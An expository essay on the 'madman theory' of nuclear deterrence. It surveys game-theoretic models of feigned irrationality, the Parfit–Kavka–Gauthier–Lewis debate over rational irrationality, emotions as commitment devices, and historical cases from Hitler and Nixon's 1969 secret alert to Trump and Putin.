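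Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance that A is crazy. A sane A can't always stay at peace, because B would then take any attack as proof of madness and surrender, so a sane A would gain by attacking. It can't always attack either, because B would then be 99 percent sure that the attacker was sane and would retaliate. In equilibrium, a sane A attacks about one time in ten, and B retaliates against about nine attacks in ten. The chance of war is about 10 percent, ten times the chance that A is crazy, and in roughly nine wars out of ten both leaders are sane.

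The same formulas show what happens as the doubt about A grows:

| Chance that A is crazy | Chance that A attacks | Chance of war | What a sane A can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| 1% | 11% | 10% | 2 |
| 5% | 55% | 50% | 2 |
| 9% | 99% | 90% | 2 |
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 3 |

Below a threshold of about 9 percent, A's pretence gains it nothing on average and makes war more likely. Above the threshold, B always surrenders. War is therefore most likely in this example when A's pretence is almost convincing, because A attacks and B resists nearly every time.

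These numbers depend heavily on B's weakness. If B would get 2 from an armistice and A only 1, a 1 percent doubt produces a 1 percent chance of war. Most wars in the example are also limited and end in an armistice, since total war requires a crazy A.

In Acharya and Grillo's full model, either country may be crazy, and B can make an offer after an attack. A reputation motive leads a leader to pretend to be crazy to get a better settlement. An opposing defence motive leads him to take a hard line, at some risk of escalation, to make pretending less profitable for his opponent. When both countries are very likely to be sane, each pretends some of the time and neither gains. A leader would do better if he could promise to pretend less often, but nobody would believe him. Pretending becomes profitable when there is much doubt about his sanity and little about his opponent's. A leader whose opponent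 is likely enough to be crazy keeps the peace.

These results partly support the fear that feigned madness will defeat itself. When the doubt is small on both sides, opponents resist often enough to cancel the gain. But they can't make the pretence entirely pointless, because some attackers might really be mad.

### Does rational deterrence need madmen?

In all these models, a sane leader's threat works because the opponent might mistake him for a leader who really is mad. Zagare and Kilgour think that a theory of rational deterrence shouldn't rest on irrational threats. They point out that some theorists who believe nuclear weapons keep the peace would let them spread selectively, but not to "crazy states". This exception contradicts those theorists' own axioms that all states are alike and rational. In Zagare and Kilgour's alternative, perfect deterrence theory, a threat is credible when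 the threatener would prefer carrying it out to backing down. The opponent may be unsure which the threatener prefers. The theory doesn't treat nuclear weapons as special and applies equally to states without them.

The objection mostly does not apply to Kreps and Wilson's model. Their crazy defender likes fighting, so he is rational in the game theorist's sense when he fights, and their sane defender fights only when protecting his reputation is worth more to him than avoiding the fight. Each player would be willing to carry out his strategy at every point in the game. Zagare and Kilgour could accept this as a case of uncertainty about an opponent's preferences. The objection applies better to the models of Milgrom and Roberts and of Acharya and Grillo, whose crazy types follow fixed rules instead of weighing consequences. Drawing on other scholars, Acharya and Grillo suggest that a real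 leader might behave this way because his temperament keeps him from committing to peace or because pride and wishful thinking distort his beliefs.

Acharya and Grillo reply that it is also unrealistic to assume every leader is certain that every other leader is rational. They cite a report that the American general John Abizaid worried in 2005 that Iran's new president seemed "unbalanced, crazy even". If governments have such doubts, a theory that leaves the doubts out will miss some of the reasons governments fight or give way.

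Kreps and Wilson themselves raised a more damaging criticism. They suspected that a theorist could get almost any result he liked by choosing the right small doubt for challengers to have about the defender, and they admitted that nothing in game theory would tell him which doubt to choose. Challengers who suspect that a defender always fights will behave quite differently from challengers who suspect that he attacks anyone who looks weak. The models therefore prove that a sane leader can profit from a reputation for madness if his opponents have the right suspicion, but mathematics can't settle whether they have it.

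### Where the models favour feigning

A sane leader can profit from a reputation for madness only if he has a long series of disputes ahead of him and cares about the later ones. With the payoffs in the chain-store example, a sane defender who values the next round at less than a third of the present one gives way to the first challenger. The damage from a fight matters just as much. A firm can survive a price war and a government can survive a trade war, so either can fight to build a reputation and make up the losses later. If a fight does 1,000 times as much damage as an unchallenged period is worth, the defender would need more than 1,000 such periods to make up the loss. The argument from reputation therefore suits tariffs and border skirmishes much better than nuclear war.

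A leader whose sanity is in doubt also does best against an opponent whom everyone considers sane and who has little reputation of his own to protect. If both leaders' sanity is equally in doubt, they can expect a damaging contest that leaves neither better off.

A leader can build a reputation for madness only if later opponents see what the leader does. In the chain-store models, every challenger knows how the defender responded to all the earlier ones, so a fight that nobody hears about does nothing for the defender's reputation. By the same logic, a leader who has to give way should do it secretly.

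Finally, because of the assurance problem, the leader must imitate a crazy type who spares those who yield. In the chain-store game, a challenger who stays out is safe even from a crazy defender. If a crazy defender attacked half of those who stayed out, and hurt them as much as he would in a fight, the probability of craziness needed to deter the last challenger would rise from 50 to 67 percent. The crazy type must also demand only what an opponent would rather give up than fight over. Acharya and Grillo note that if a crazy attacker wanted more than his victim would lose by fighting, the victim would never offer it, and a sane attacker would gain nothing by imitating the crazy one.

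## Whether it is rational to make oneself irrational

A leader who is a poor actor could try to become mad instead of pretending. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a man who does this, in a case called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A robber breaks into the man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens a safe full of gold within five minutes. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may well kill the whole family anyway, because they could describe his car. If the man refuses, the robber may well shoot a child to show that he means it.

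The man drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. Soon he is reeling about the room, telling the robber that he loves his children and so wants them killed. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks him to go on. No threat can now get the safe open, so the robber can only leave. He also has less reason to kill the man, who is unlikely to note down a number plate in that state.

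Parfit thought that taking the drug was rational on any plausible theory, but that what the man does under its influence is very irrational. He called this combination "rational irrationality". Kahn's "rationality of irrationality" was much the same idea.

The robbery is a much easier case than a nuclear crisis. The man takes the drug to protect himself from someone else's threat, whereas Kahn's new Hitler uses madness to make threats. The man is also unlikely to do much harm, because the drug wears off quickly and he has no gun, but a president who took it would have a nuclear arsenal.

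The man in the story never has to carry out a threat either. If a leader makes himself willing to carry out a ruinous threat, his opponent may still defy him, and philosophers disagree about whether carrying it out would then be rational.

### Kavka's paradoxes

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Gregory Kavka (1978) considered a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate. Bluffing won't work, because spies or leaks would probably expose it. He cited Kahn among the writers who thought nuclear deterrence requires a real intention to retaliate. But if the attack came, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people, and the country knows this would be wrong.

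Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of attack is 50 percent if the country doesn't intend to retaliate and 5 percent if it does. An attack would kill 100 million people, and retaliation would kill another 100 million. The expected death toll is 50 million without the intention and 10 million with it (5 percent of 200 million), so the country has a very strong reason to form the intention. If the attack comes anyway, the country has an equally strong reason not to retaliate, since doing so would double the number of dead.

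Kavka drew three conclusions that most people would reject at first sight:

- It can be right to form an intention to do something that it would be wrong to do.
- A rational and morally good person can't form that intention.
- It can therefore be right for a good person to try to corrupt himself.

People normally judge an intention by the act it leads to, because an intention rarely has any other important effect. A deterrent intention, such as the intention to retaliate if attacked, also affects what somebody else does. If it succeeds, the retaliation never happens, which is why it can be right to form the intention. But vowing to do something isn't enough to make one intend it. A rational and good leader knows that if he were attacked he would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, so he can't sincerely intend to.

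Kavka mentions that the leader could hand the decision to people known to be vengeful, or to machines that retaliate automatically, as Kahn's Doomsday Machine would. If neither is available, the leader has to turn himself, perhaps through some kind of re-education, into a person who cares more about revenge than about innocent lives. By the same argument, a leader who is already vengeful enough to deter an attack might do wrong by reforming.

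One objection is that bluffing would usually be easier than corrupting oneself. Kavka agreed that bluffing is often promising and that real cases of this kind must be rare. He replied that a leader could bluff while trying to change.

If Kavka is right, a sane and decent leader can't copy the driver in Kahn's game of chicken just by deciding not to swerve. He has to make swerving impossible, as the driver does by throwing out the steering wheel, or become a different sort of person. Kavka thought that trying to change one's moral beliefs was more likely to succeed than trying to become irrational.

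### Should the leader carry out a threat that has failed?

The philosopher David Gauthier denied that there was any paradox. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), he argued that if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is also rational to retaliate. The country in the example chose a policy with an expected toll of 10 million deaths over one with an expected toll of 50 million. It could get the lower toll only by being willing to retaliate. Gauthier thought that nobody could consistently accept the policy and reject the actions it required.

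On Gauthier's view, Kahn's phrase is a mistake, because a driver who commits himself for good reasons and then crashes has not acted irrationally at any point. A leader would need to convince his opponents only that he reasons as Gauthier does, not that he is mad. That could be difficult, and the game theorists Brams and Kilgour objected that Gauthier's calculation is sensible only if some prior commitment guarantees that the retaliator will carry out the threat. If the enemy suspects that the leader will reconsider after an attack, the chance of attack may be well above 5 percent.

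In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), David Lewis accepted the paradox but thought it harmless. He argued that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different actions, so one can be right and the other wrong. In the example, forming the intention is justified because it lowers expected deaths from 50 million to 10 million. That reduction can't justify retaliating, which could only raise the toll from 100 million to 200 million. Lewis thought this held both for morality and for choosing the best means to one's ends.

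Lewis also noticed a difficulty for his own view. To make himself really intend to retaliate, a leader would have to give himself a desire that would move him to do it, and retaliating would then satisfy that desire. Lewis replied that this makes retaliating rational only in a minimal sense, because it would still frustrate the leader's desires taken as a whole.

Lewis did not think that actual nuclear deterrence worked this way. After an attack, a president would not know how many missiles the enemy had left or whether his own country could survive. A counterattack might destroy unfired weapons and save what remained of the country, so it might be the best gamble. An enemy has plenty to fear from a president who intends to retaliate only if it would be right, and Lewis concluded that the president did not need wicked or irrational intentions.

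Lewis's argument is most convincing for a direct attack on the United States. It is weaker for a threat to start a nuclear war over an ally, because the president would know exactly what he was putting at risk. Lewis thought that credibility was probably not a problem for that threat either, but his reasons were mainly the size of the American arsenal and the caution of Soviet leaders.

### Gauthier changes his mind

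Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew his defence of deterrence. He still believed that a rational person should sometimes keep a commitment even when it no longer benefits him.

Gauthier thought it a mistake to call a way of reasoning rational if it defeats the aims of the person who uses it. He illustrated this with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The farmer whose crops ripen first would gain from his neighbour's help with the harvest, even if he had to help in return. But he is about to retire to Florida, and once his crops are in he will have nothing to gain by helping his neighbour. If he decides each action separately by its consequences, he can't sincerely promise to help, so his neighbour won't help him, and both do worse than if they had helped each other.

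Gauthier argued the same way about a puzzle that Kavka had published in 1983. A rich scholar who is very good at judging intentions will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes that you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. In the morning you will have no reason to drink, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to. Kavka thought that drinking couldn't be rational, but Gauthier said that a rational person would drink. He pointed out that it would be worth spending the night tied to a couch with a tube in your mouth if that convinced the scholar, and that making up your mind to drink is an easier way to get the same money.

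In the 1994 paper he proposed that keeping such a commitment is rational only if it leaves you better off than you would have expected to be had you never made it. The farmer passes this test, because exchanging help is better than harvesting alone. The toxin drinker also passes, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. The country that has suffered a nuclear attack fails, because even if an attack had been certain without the threat, it would have killed 100 million people, and retaliating raises the toll to 200 million.

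Threats differ from promises here because a person has to carry out a threat only when it has failed. The neighbour has already helped by the time the farmer has to repay him, but a leader has to punish an opponent only if the threat did not deter him. Gauthier concluded that a rational person, who can foresee this, can't sincerely make an ordinary threat of this kind.

This later view supports Kahn's idea more than it might seem to. If a rational leader can't sincerely threaten something ruinous, then only a leader who is irrational or has given up control, like Kahn's drunken driver, can make the threat in earnest.

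Gauthier allowed one exception, for policies. Suppose a firm answers every price cut by its competitors with a price war. The policy earns the firm 10 in each year that competitors don't cut prices, and a price war costs it 30. After five years without a price cut, the firm is 50 better off than it would have been without the policy. A price war would still leave it 20 better off, so on Gauthier's test it should fight. A nuclear war could easily destroy more than decades of successful deterrence had gained, so the exception would rarely cover nuclear retaliation.

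### The fatal coconut

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, rejected Gauthier's basic assumption that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is useful to have. His main example had already appeared in *Reasons and Persons*. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One is a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats, however much doing so harms him. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and by threatening to set it off he makes the other man his slave.

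The slave can free himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who ignores threats even when giving in would be better for him. Once the bomber sees the change, he has no reason to threaten the slave, because carrying out the threat would kill them both. Becoming a threat-ignorer is therefore a good gamble. But one day the bomber forgets that the slave has changed and threatens to destroy the island unless he gets a coconut. The slave refuses, and both men die.

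Parfit thought it was rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats, but irrational to die for a coconut. Gauthier at first said that refusing to hand it over was rational. He later narrowed his view to say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while one can still believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. Parfit replied with a version of the story in which being a threat-ignorer once saved the man's life and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The man is better off overall for having acquired the disposition, so under Gauthier's revised principle he should keep the coconut and die minutes before his rescue.

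The same objection applies to Gauthier's exception for policies. If a price war can now only lose the firm money, five profitable years are a poor reason to start one. Gauthier could have said that a disposition must still be useful when one acts on it, but then he would have lost his case for keeping promises, because the farmer has no further use for being trustworthy once his own crops are in.

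Parfit also returned to the robbery. Gauthier had said that the drugged man's behaviour was rational because it convinced the robber that threats were useless. Parfit now supposed that the robber sees the man drink the drug and already knows what it does. The man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them and beats his children because he loves them. He gains from being mad, but these acts don't help him, since the robber would leave even if the man sat quietly in a chair. Gauthier's principle still makes the acts rational, because they come from a state that is useful to be in. Parfit regarded them as unwelcome side effects of that state.

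Nuclear retaliation has the same structure, because the intention to retaliate deters, but retaliating adds nothing once deterrence has failed. Parfit replied "So what?" to Gauthier's 1984 claim that a deterrer has a reason for "sticking to her guns" because the expected value of her policy depended on her willingness to do so.

Parfit's position is the stronger one. It supports Kahn's claim that becoming irrational can be rational, but it also implies that a leader whose threat has failed has every reason to back out if he still can. His opponent can work this out beforehand, so the madness or the machine has to remain in place after the threat fails. A leader who keeps a secret way out is only bluffing.

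### When a threat-fulfiller meets a threat-ignorer

Suppose a threat-fulfiller demands something worth 20, and that carrying out his threat would cost the target 100 and himself 50. These figures are invented, but they show why the two dispositions are so dangerous together:

| The threat-fulfiller meets | What happens | He gets | The target gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An ordinary target** | The target gives in | +20 | −20 |
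| **A threat-ignorer he recognises** | He makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| **A threat-ignorer he fails to recognise** | The target refuses and he punishes | −50 | −100 |

A threat-ignorer is safe only if other people can recognize him as one. If threat-fulfillers threaten every ordinary target they meet, an ordinary target loses 20 each time, while a threat-ignorer loses 100 each time they mistake him for an ordinary target. He does better than an ordinary target if this happens in fewer than 20 percent of his meetings. This threshold equals Ellsberg's critical risk for a demand of 20 backed by a punishment of 100.

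If threat-fulfillers can't tell threat-ignorers from other targets at all, they gain by threatening everyone as long as fewer than two in seven targets are threat-ignorers. The threat-ignorers then suffer the punishments without stopping the threats.

Parfit worked out what might happen if people could no longer deceive one another. Each person would probably do better to become both a threat-fulfiller and a threat-ignorer, if others did not copy him. But if everyone changed, everyone might be worse off, because threats would no longer succeed and an occasional misjudgement would still lead to disaster. If misjudgements occurred in 5 percent of meetings, the target would expect to lose 5 and the threatener 2.5, compared with 0 for both if nobody had changed. People would then have some reason to stop being threat-fulfillers, but everyone else could exploit anyone who stopped ignoring threats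 alone.

Parfit noted that a weak country with weapons that could destroy both sides might protect itself by becoming a threat-fulfiller, and he thought this might partly explain why the French general Pierre Gallois welcomed the spread of nuclear weapons. That protection might last only until stronger countries learned to ignore threats.

Becoming a threat-ignorer is thus a possible answer to Kahn's mad leader, but governments are much harder to read than Parfit's islanders. A government can't prove that it would ignore a terrible threat by ignoring a small one, because a shrewd government that would give in to the terrible threat would also ignore the small one to look stubborn. The mad leader can also move first and threaten to punish any attempt to become a threat-ignorer, which starts another commitment race.

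### Anger as a commitment

The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1987 that emotions can guarantee threats and promises. In his model, a selfish person moves first, and a second person responds with anger or gratitude. The second person will give up some of his own money to hurt someone who has treated him badly. If the first person knows this, he has a selfish reason to behave well, so the angry person can end up richer than a calm one would.

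Another economist, Robert Frank, gave an everyday example in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). A man owns a briefcase worth $200, and taking a thief to court would cost him $300 in lost earnings. A thief who expects him to go to court only if it saves him money can steal the briefcase safely. But if the thief expects him to be furious and go to court anyway, the thief leaves the briefcase alone, and the owner never has to lose the $300. Frank thought that this works only if other people can recognise such a temper and it is hard to fake. He pointed to blushing and to facial expressions that most people can't produce at will.

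Economists have studied a similar situation in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, say $100, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money will accept $1. If the proposer knows that the responder will reject anything under $40, he does better to offer $40. Werner Güth and two colleagues published the first experiments in 1982. In the many that followed, proposers usually offered between 40 and 50 percent, and responders often rejected offers below 20 percent.

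An irritable responder loses money if nobody knows he is irritable. Suppose proposers who know offer him $40, while the rest offer $20, which he refuses. A calm responder accepts $20 from every proposer. The irritable responder does better on average only if more than half of the proposers know he is irritable.

Many of these experiments paired strangers who played only once, so a responder could not gain a reputation by refusing. Refusals in these games fit Frank's view that people reject low offers out of feeling rather than calculation. They also fit the view that people bring habits into the laboratory from dealings with neighbours and colleagues, where refusing a bad offer does benefit them. A responder who would rather punish meanness than have $20 is rational in the game theorist's sense when he refuses. He resembles Parfit's drugged man only if he regrets refusing once he has calmed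 down.

Evolution can favour a disposition that sometimes ruins the person who has it, if it helps on average. Frank and Hirshleifer could therefore explain why people have tempers without settling the dispute between Gauthier and Parfit.

For Kahn's purposes, this means a threat of retaliation may be more believable than a strategist's calculation suggests, even if nobody acts mad. Lewis doubted that a man could love his country without being at all disposed to harm its enemies. He did not think this excused nuclear revenge, which would mostly harm people who had no say in the attack.

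Anger does much less to support a threat to start a nuclear war over a distant ally, since an attack on that ally is less likely to enrage a president than the destruction of his own cities. The argument that having a temper is beneficial on average has the same weakness as the argument from reputation, since no later gains could make up for a nuclear war.

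## The historical record, from Hitler to Trump

To test these arguments against a real case, a historian has to find out what the leader threatened, whether his apparent irrationality was an act, what his opponents believed and what they did next. The opponents' beliefs are usually the hardest to establish, because the evidence tends to be in closed archives or in memoirs that officials wrote long afterwards.

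### Hitler's threats and promises

Kahn and Ellsberg both had Hitler in mind when they described the advantages of madness. In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a border region that Germany had promised to keep free of soldiers. His army was still weak, and he reportedly admitted later that it would have had to retreat if the French had marched in. Two years later he took Austria, after raging at its chancellor in a meeting. Some of the rage was staged. At one point he shouted for General Keitel, who hurried in and found that Hitler had no orders for him.

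In September 1938 Hitler threatened war unless Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland, where most people spoke German. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, wrote to his sister that the fate of hundreds of millions of people depended on one man who was "half mad". After meeting Hitler two weeks later, he wrote that he thought Hitler would keep his word. An opponent who believes both things has good reason to give in, as Chamberlain did at Munich. McManus (2025), in *The Limits of the Madman Theory*, calls Hitler the best example of a leader whose threat of war and promise of peace were both credible. Some British officials who dealt with him thought he was extreme only about creating a greater Germany.

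Chamberlain also had ordinary reasons to give way. Britain had not finished rearming, France did not want to fight, and many people in Britain thought the Sudeten Germans had a fair claim. A calm dictator with the same army might therefore have got the same deal.

In March 1939 Hitler occupied the rest of the Czech lands, where few people were German. His threats were as frightening as before, but nobody could now trust his promises. Britain guaranteed Poland's independence within weeks and went to war when he attacked Poland in September. Britain's change of policy is good evidence for the assurance problem, and it supports that idea better than Munich supports the value of seeming mad.

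### Khrushchev over Berlin

In November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin. He threatened to use nuclear weapons and often shouted and turned red when he met Western officials. McManus thinks he deliberately cultivated an image of irrationality, and that it convinced some Americans at first. John Foster Dulles said that Khrushchev was drunk much of the time and "could be expected to commit irrational acts".

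The Western powers stayed in Berlin anyway. In August 1961 East Germany built a wall around West Berlin, which stopped its own citizens from escaping but did not remove the Western troops.

Khrushchev may have done better in the Cuban missile crisis, although he had to withdraw his missiles. He first offered to remove them on mild terms, then demanded more. McManus thinks this unpredictability helped persuade Kennedy to remove American missiles from Turkey. But American officials already considered those missiles obsolete, so Kennedy gave up something he valued little.

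Richard Nixon was still impressed by Khrushchev. He told an interviewer in 1985 that Khrushchev had been a master of nuclear threats because he "scared the hell out of people" (Krepon, 2015, *Nuclear Weapons and Nixon's Madman Theory*).

### What Nixon believed about Korea

Nixon, who had been Eisenhower's vice president, believed that nuclear threats had ended the Korean War. *Nixon Wanted the "Other Side" to Think He and Kissinger "Might be Crazy"* (Burr and Kimball, 2015) traces this belief to Eisenhower. In 1965 Eisenhower told President Johnson that he had warned China through Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru, and that the warning had played a decisive part in ending the war.

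State Department officials then searched for the warning and found no document with so specific a threat. In his notes of his talk with Nehru in May 1953, Dulles recorded only that the United States would probably make a "stronger, rather than lesser, military exertion" if the peace talks failed. Burr and Kimball think other considerations mattered far more to Mao Zedong. Nixon may therefore have been copying a threat that was never made or had little effect.

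H. R. Haldeman, who became Nixon's chief of staff, reported the phrase "Madman Theory" in his memoir *The Ends of Power* (1978). He recalled Nixon explaining the plan to him during the 1968 campaign. Aides would let slip to the North Vietnamese that an angry Nixon had his hand on the nuclear button. Nixon predicted that Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, would be in Paris within two days, begging for peace.

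Haldeman wrote this ten years after the conversation, and Henry Kissinger later contradicted him, telling Suri over lunch that there had never been a madman theory in operation (*Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam*). But Burr and Kimball published a memorandum from August 1972 in which Kissinger told a Pentagon official that the president's strategy was to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think "we might be 'crazy'". The memorandum makes Haldeman's account much more believable, at least in substance.

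### A year of warnings

Nixon's aides began staging the act soon after he took office in January 1969. In February the Pentagon's Joint Staff proposed a series of real or feigned operations to frighten North Vietnam, including a visit to the Far East by experts in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, passed the list on but wrote that he was more impressed by the disadvantages than by the likely benefits. In March Kissinger sent Nixon a paper arguing that the administration had to make the Soviet Union worry "that we are losing our patience and may get out of control".

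In the spring the Navy practised laying mines in the Philippines to make Hanoi expect the Americans to close Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port. On Kissinger's instructions, the White House adviser Leonard Garment told Soviet officials in Moscow that Nixon was paranoid and capable of barbaric cruelty. In July Nixon asked a French intermediary to warn Hanoi that he would take "measures of great consequence and force" unless the peace talks produced a solution by 1 November. That month Nguyen Van Thieu, South Vietnam's president, told a political meeting that Nixon's advisers were urging him to use a nuclear weapon against the North. Kimball and Burr (2018) ask when Thieu heard this and from whom.

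In September, Kissinger's staff drafted a plan that included a nuclear strike on three mountain passes between North Vietnam and Laos, and another on the two railway lines to China. Krepon notes, however, that Burr and Kimball found no evidence that Nixon or Kissinger seriously meant to use nuclear weapons. On 27 September, Nixon telephoned by arrangement while Kissinger was meeting the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, so that Kissinger could tell Dobrynin that "the train had just left the station".

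Nixon then dropped even the conventional attack. Opponents of the war had planned huge demonstrations for mid-October and mid-November, and he feared how they would react if he started bombing between the two. Laird also warned him that the military's plan could lose more than 100 aircraft in five days without producing a decisive result. With his deadline approaching, Nixon ordered a nuclear alert instead.

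### The secret alert of October 1969

The alert lasted from 13 to 30 October, and the Pentagon called it a readiness test. Bombers stood ready on the ground, missile submarines put to sea, and warships manoeuvred from the Atlantic to the Sea of Japan. An American destroyer followed a Soviet merchant ship. On 27 October, Suri writes, eighteen B-52 bombers loaded with nuclear weapons began an eighteen-hour flight toward the Soviet Union. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) reprints the order for the operation, which had the bombers circle over eastern Alaska.

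The White House wanted Moscow to notice these measures without being alarmed, and it wanted to hide them from the American public and allies. The Pentagon told its commanders that their actions should be "discernible to the Soviets but should not be threatening", and it left the formal alert level unchanged. Most commanders never learned what the operation was for. Krepon thinks these restrictions help explain why the operation failed, since Nixon could not frighten the Soviet leaders enough without also frightening Americans and their allies.

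Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, conclude that the operation "produced the worst of all worlds" because it was both ineffective and dangerous. They found that officers fought some of Nixon's orders, ignored or manipulated others, and carried out a few with more vigor than he had intended. The force movements that a Soviet analyst might have used to judge Nixon's state of mind therefore partly reflected his generals' preferences.

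The alert was dangerous partly because the Pentagon had already scheduled a worldwide exercise for the same time, in which officers would send practice messages about using nuclear weapons. An intelligence official warned that Soviet listeners might pick up such a message while watching real bombers prepare. Laird wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, so Laird limited the exercise to officials in the Washington area.

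Historians still disagree about the alert's purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011) reports that State Department historians could not explain it definitively, even with full access to the secret files. Burr and Kimball have good evidence that the alert concerned Vietnam. On 17 October Haldeman wrote in his diary that Kissinger had "all sorts of signal-type activity" under way to jar the Soviet Union and North Vietnam. The orders also called for signs that the United States was preparing for any eventuality around 1 November, the date of Nixon's ultimatum.

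The other explanation is that Nixon wanted to stop the Soviet Union from attacking China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March, and in August a Soviet diplomat had raised with an American official the idea of a strike on China's nuclear sites. Nixon told Time magazine in 1985 that he had needed to let Moscow know he would not tolerate such an attack. He may have had both aims, but the documents about Vietnam date from the weeks of the alert, while his remark to Time came sixteen years later.

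### What Moscow made of it

Burr and Kimball found no evidence in Soviet officials' memoirs that they knew about the alert. But American intelligence detected some reactions at the time. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that the Soviet navy had noticed American ships in the Gulf of Aden, and Soviet ships in the Red Sea reversed course on 21 October. Krepon concludes that Moscow noticed the alert and responded quietly, but did not change its policy. The Los Angeles Times article *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* suggests other reasons for Moscow's silence: the Soviet leaders may not have cared, or may have had less influence over Hanoi than Nixon thought.

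Dobrynin met Nixon on 20 October, in the middle of the alert. Krepon writes that the ambassador correctly took the mixed messages he received for a bluff. But Dobrynin's report to Moscow described a president who could not control himself on the subject of Vietnam, even in front of a foreign ambassador. The act, or Nixon's real temper, had made some impression, but it produced no help with Vietnam.

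Some evidence suggests that the alert made the Soviet Union more cautious. Latham (2026), in *Trump's erratic, chaotic shifts in strategy follow a long tradition*, writes that the alert seems to have "reinforced Soviet caution", though he cites no document. On 20 October, Soviet and Chinese negotiators began border talks, and Dobrynin told Nixon that Moscow was ready to start negotiating limits on nuclear arms. Kissinger later wrote that uncertainty about how the Americans would react was a main reason the Soviet Union put off attacking China.

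The dates weaken this case. China had publicly agreed to the border talks on 7 October, six days before the alert began, and Moscow had first agreed to arms talks in 1968. At most, the alert could have strengthened a caution that already existed.

Burr and Kimball are certain that the alert had no effect on Soviet policy toward Vietnam or on North Vietnam's position in the talks. The war went on until the armistice of January 1973, and South Vietnam collapsed in 1975. Krepon mentions the argument that heavy bombing and mining in 1972 influenced Hanoi more than the nuclear hints had. Burr and Kimball reply that Nixon meant those attacks mainly to reassure Thieu, who was refusing the terms.

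Nixon tried to frighten the Soviet Union into making North Vietnam give up a war that mattered far more to Hanoi than to Moscow. Even if his show of irrationality had terrified Soviet leaders, they might not have been able to make Hanoi give in.

### Saddam Hussein, Qaddafi and the 1995 paper

McManus found no evidence that Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi dictator, tried to look mad, but many foreigners thought he was. An American analyst's 1991 profile mentioned his "messianic ambition for unlimited power" and paranoid outlook. Ronald Reagan called Muammar Qaddafi of Libya a "mad clown", and Reagan's defence secretary thought Qaddafi might have a venereal disease that caused bouts of madness. Both eventually lost power to American military interventions and were then killed.

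Insults of this kind are weak evidence of what a government believes. A president who wants public support for bombing a country has a reason to call its leader insane, because people don't expect him to negotiate with an irrational opponent.

Saddam was also one of the opponents American planners had in mind when they reconsidered deterrence after the Cold War. In 1995 US Strategic Command, which controls the country's nuclear forces, produced a paper called "Essentials of Post-Cold War Deterrence". It advised that "it hurts to portray ourselves as too fully rational and cool-headed", and that the United States should let its enemies think it might become irrational and vindictive if they attacked its vital interests. It also argued that an enemy would be more afraid if some parts of the government appeared out of control. The paper became public in 1998, after a researcher obtained it under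 the Freedom of Information Act.

Kahn had ruled out this kind of image for the United States, though he would have agreed that enemies should not feel too safe. The paper's version also creates less of an assurance problem than Nixon's did. It limits the madness to retaliation, so an enemy who leaves America's vital interests alone has no special reason to fear it.

The Gulf War of 1991 had tested deliberate vagueness, although not madness. President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam in a letter that he would face a terrible response if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Bush had privately decided not to use nuclear weapons, but his secretary of state, James Baker, later wrote that he had deliberately left the opposite impression. Iraq did not use chemical weapons against the American-led forces, but it set fire to hundreds of oil wells despite the same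 warning, which makes it harder to credit the threat with preventing chemical attacks.

### Kim Jong Un and Trump in 2017

In 2017 North Korea tested missiles that could reach the United States, and Donald Trump threatened it with "fire and fury like the world has never seen". Each side had doubts about the other. Trump's national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, said he would not bet an American city on the rationality of North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. Trump said in a private call that Kim "could be crazy". In *Is Trump practising the madman theory?*, an interview with Chakraborty, McManus said that Kim probably had a stronger reputation for madness than Nixon or Vladimir Putin because of Kim's extreme threats and the killing of his uncle and brother.

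In 2018 Trump became the first sitting American president to meet a North Korean leader. Supporters of either leader could say that he had frightened the other into talking. Kim gained prestige from the meeting and kept his nuclear weapons. He had announced in November 2017 that his nuclear force was complete, so he may have been waiting to finish it before turning to diplomacy. Nobody outside North Korea knows whether Kim thought Trump was mad.

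This result roughly fits the bargaining models in which both sides' sanity is in doubt, because neither leader got much of what he had demanded.

### Putin's nuclear threats since 2022

Russian president Vladimir Putin put his nuclear forces on higher alert a few days after he invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Some Western politicians thought he had changed. Marco Rubio, then a senator, suspected a neurological illness, and Boris Johnson, the British prime minister at the time of the invasion, said Putin might be "an irrational actor". It is unclear whether Putin was pretending to be irrational.

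Putin's threats had some success. NATO countries refused to send troops or to shoot down Russian aircraft over Ukraine, and McManus accepts that the threats limited their military aid at first. The United States and its allies later supplied tanks, fighter jets and long-range missiles. In November 2024 Putin said he might strike the military bases of countries that let Ukraine fire their weapons into Russia, but those countries did not reverse their policy.

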